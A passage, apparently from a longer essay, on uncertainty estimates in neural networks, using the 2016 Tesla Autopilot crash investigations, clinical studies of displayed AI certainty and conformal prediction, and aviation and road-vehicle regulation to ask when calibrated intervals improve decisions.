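The check works because the runway's shape is known and four corners provide more information than the solver needs. It cannot detect an error that moves all the corners the same way a real change of position would.

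The network in the distance example reads a single signal, so it has nothing to check that signal against. When the garage refitted the sensor, the network's predictions became 3 m too short, but its stated uncertainty did not change. A second sensor could reveal such a shift. If the two sensors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 m, so a 3 m shift does not stand out in one pair of readings. The average difference over 30 independent pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m, which makes the shift obvious.

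### Choosing a response

The fifth premise is that the source of the uncertainty indicates what to do about it. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to three sources in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*. If data uncertainty dominates, the features probably leave out something relevant. If model uncertainty dominates, the class of models may be too narrow or biased. If domain uncertainty, their term for unfamiliarity of the input, dominates, the conditions may have changed. They separate domain uncertainty from model uncertainty because the models in an ensemble can agree in a region with little data, as theirs do in one example.

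Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Business*, are less convinced that the source of uncertainty matters at the moment of decision. They argue that a self-driving car should return control to the driver whenever it is uncertain, whether because an unexpected object has appeared on the road or because snow has started to fall.

The two positions are compatible if one applies to the car and the other to its developers. A car with two seconds to act needs the total uncertainty, while developers who study its records later need to know whether to buy a better sensor or collect more images of snow. The developers have to be careful, since estimates of data noise often include the network's own errors.

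But the source of uncertainty can matter more than Verbeke and colleagues allow, even at the moment of decision. Snow makes every distance estimate less certain for the next hour, so it is sensible to drive more slowly, whereas an unidentified object 60 m ahead calls for immediate braking. Handing over to a person is the slowest option in both cases, and it works only if the person is paying attention.

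### The 2016 crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck the side of a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The truck was turning left across the car's lanes. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) with Tesla's Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. Neither the driver nor the car braked.

Kendall and Gal open their 2017 paper with this crash. They write that the perception system mistook the trailer's white side for bright sky, and that a system able to assign high uncertainty to this mistake might have been able to make better decisions and "likely avoid disaster". This claim assumes both that the uncertainty would have been high and that a high value would have led to a better decision. Two US agencies investigated the crash, and their findings are relevant to both assumptions.

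The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree, and that Tesla had designed both for rear-end collisions. The camera system recognised vehicles from a large set of rear-end images, so the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

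The car had not registered an obstacle, so it had no distance estimate to put a prediction interval around. The system failed at detection, and the intervals in this argument apply only to the step after it.

Kendall and Gal's own networks instead make a prediction for every pixel, whether or not an object is there. Such a network could have shown high uncertainty across the trailer. Verbeke and colleagues take this view, interpreting Tesla's phrase "extremely rare circumstances" as a sign of high model uncertainty. If the training images showed few trailers from the side, a good measure of model uncertainty should have been high. But the members of an actual ensemble might still have agreed on the wrong answer, as ensemble members did on tissue images from a new hospital.

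Data uncertainty might have been high too. Kendall and Gal expect it to be very high for a featureless wall, and a plain white trailer resembles one. But open sky is also featureless, so a car that braked whenever part of its view was bright and blank would also brake for clear sky.

Running a newer network on the original images cannot settle the question, because the images the NTSB recovered from the car did not include the crash.

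High uncertainty would probably not have changed what the car did under the existing rule. NHTSA notes that manufacturers designed their object classifiers to avoid braking for false targets, and uncertainty in the camera's output would have been a reason not to brake. An earlier industry project had tested automatic braking for crossing traffic and found it unreliable, partly because false activations were hard to avoid. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed their braking systems for such crossings through the 2016 model year.

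A different rule could have helped. NHTSA's reconstruction indicates that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 119 km/h and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needed about 91 m to stop, so automatic braking that began 2.8 seconds before the impact would have been enough. If the uncertainty had risen early, there would also have been time for a warning.

It is hard to say whether the driver would have responded to a warning. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a reminder seven times and sounded a first chime after six of them, but never sounded the second, louder one. The driver therefore did respond to sounds, though touching a steering wheel takes much less attention than recognising a truck.

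The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system outside the manufacturer's guidance. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps, but the car did not stop the driver from using it on this road, which had ordinary intersections.

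Restricting Autopilot to its tested conditions would have kept it off on that road without any estimate of uncertainty. The driver would then have been steering, although even an attentive driver might have hit a truck that failed to yield. The crash is therefore better evidence for such restrictions than for calibrated intervals. An uncertainty estimate might have helped, but only with a new braking rule and a tolerance for more false alarms.

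### When a person reads the uncertainty

In medicine, the output usually goes to a person who decides what to do, so the benefit of a calibrated statement of certainty depends on how that person uses it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of experiments with clinicians, found only two studies on the effect of showing the system's certainty. In one, showing it improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the stated certainty was high. The review suggests they may have deferred to the system too readily. In the other, when certainty was low, explanations of the system's advice helped experts but not non-experts.

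Deferring to high stated certainty is reasonable if the statement is calibrated and the clinician has no other information. But clinicians usually have other information, such as the patient's history, and they lose its benefit when they stop consulting it. A 95% interval can be correct on average and still lead to a worse decision for a patient whose history should have raised doubts.

High coverage can also make predictions less useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested three conformal methods with three networks that classify abnormal cells. Each method returns a set of possible classes, the classification counterpart of a prediction interval. The researchers compared these sets with the classes several experts had chosen for the same image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes the experts considered unlikely.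 A clinician who treats every class in such a set as plausible may order tests for conditions that no expert would have suspected.

Both findings concern classification, so they do not show how people use an interval around a number. They do indicate that a study of coverage cannot replace a study of decisions. A direct test would give some clinicians the prediction alone and others the prediction with its interval, then compare their error rates and how often they catch the system's mistakes.

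### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Civil aviation has the clearest requirement. According to Bruvik and colleagues, the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require a navigation system to work correctly or be marked as unavailable. Protection levels enforce this operational requirement, called integrity. It covers undetected faults, so a calibrated interval for ordinary noise would not satisfy it.

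The rules for neural networks in aircraft are less settled. Valentin and colleagues describe proposals from industry and regulators for developing these systems and handling their uncertainty, and say that it is still difficult to build systems that meet the proposals. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* cites documents from the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to explain why calibration matters for certification.

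After the 2016 crash, road-vehicle agencies looked at how the car performed and the conditions in which it was used. NHTSA tested on a track whether the car avoided collisions, found no defect and closed its investigation. Its 2016 policy on automated vehicles was voluntary and dealt mainly with higher levels of automation than Autopilot's. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Its investigation focused on five safety issues, which included how to monitor drivers' attention and what data cars should record, but not uncertainty in the car's perception.

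In medicine, the good practice guide by Harris and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to recommending calibrated intervals, but it is guidance and has no legal force of its own.
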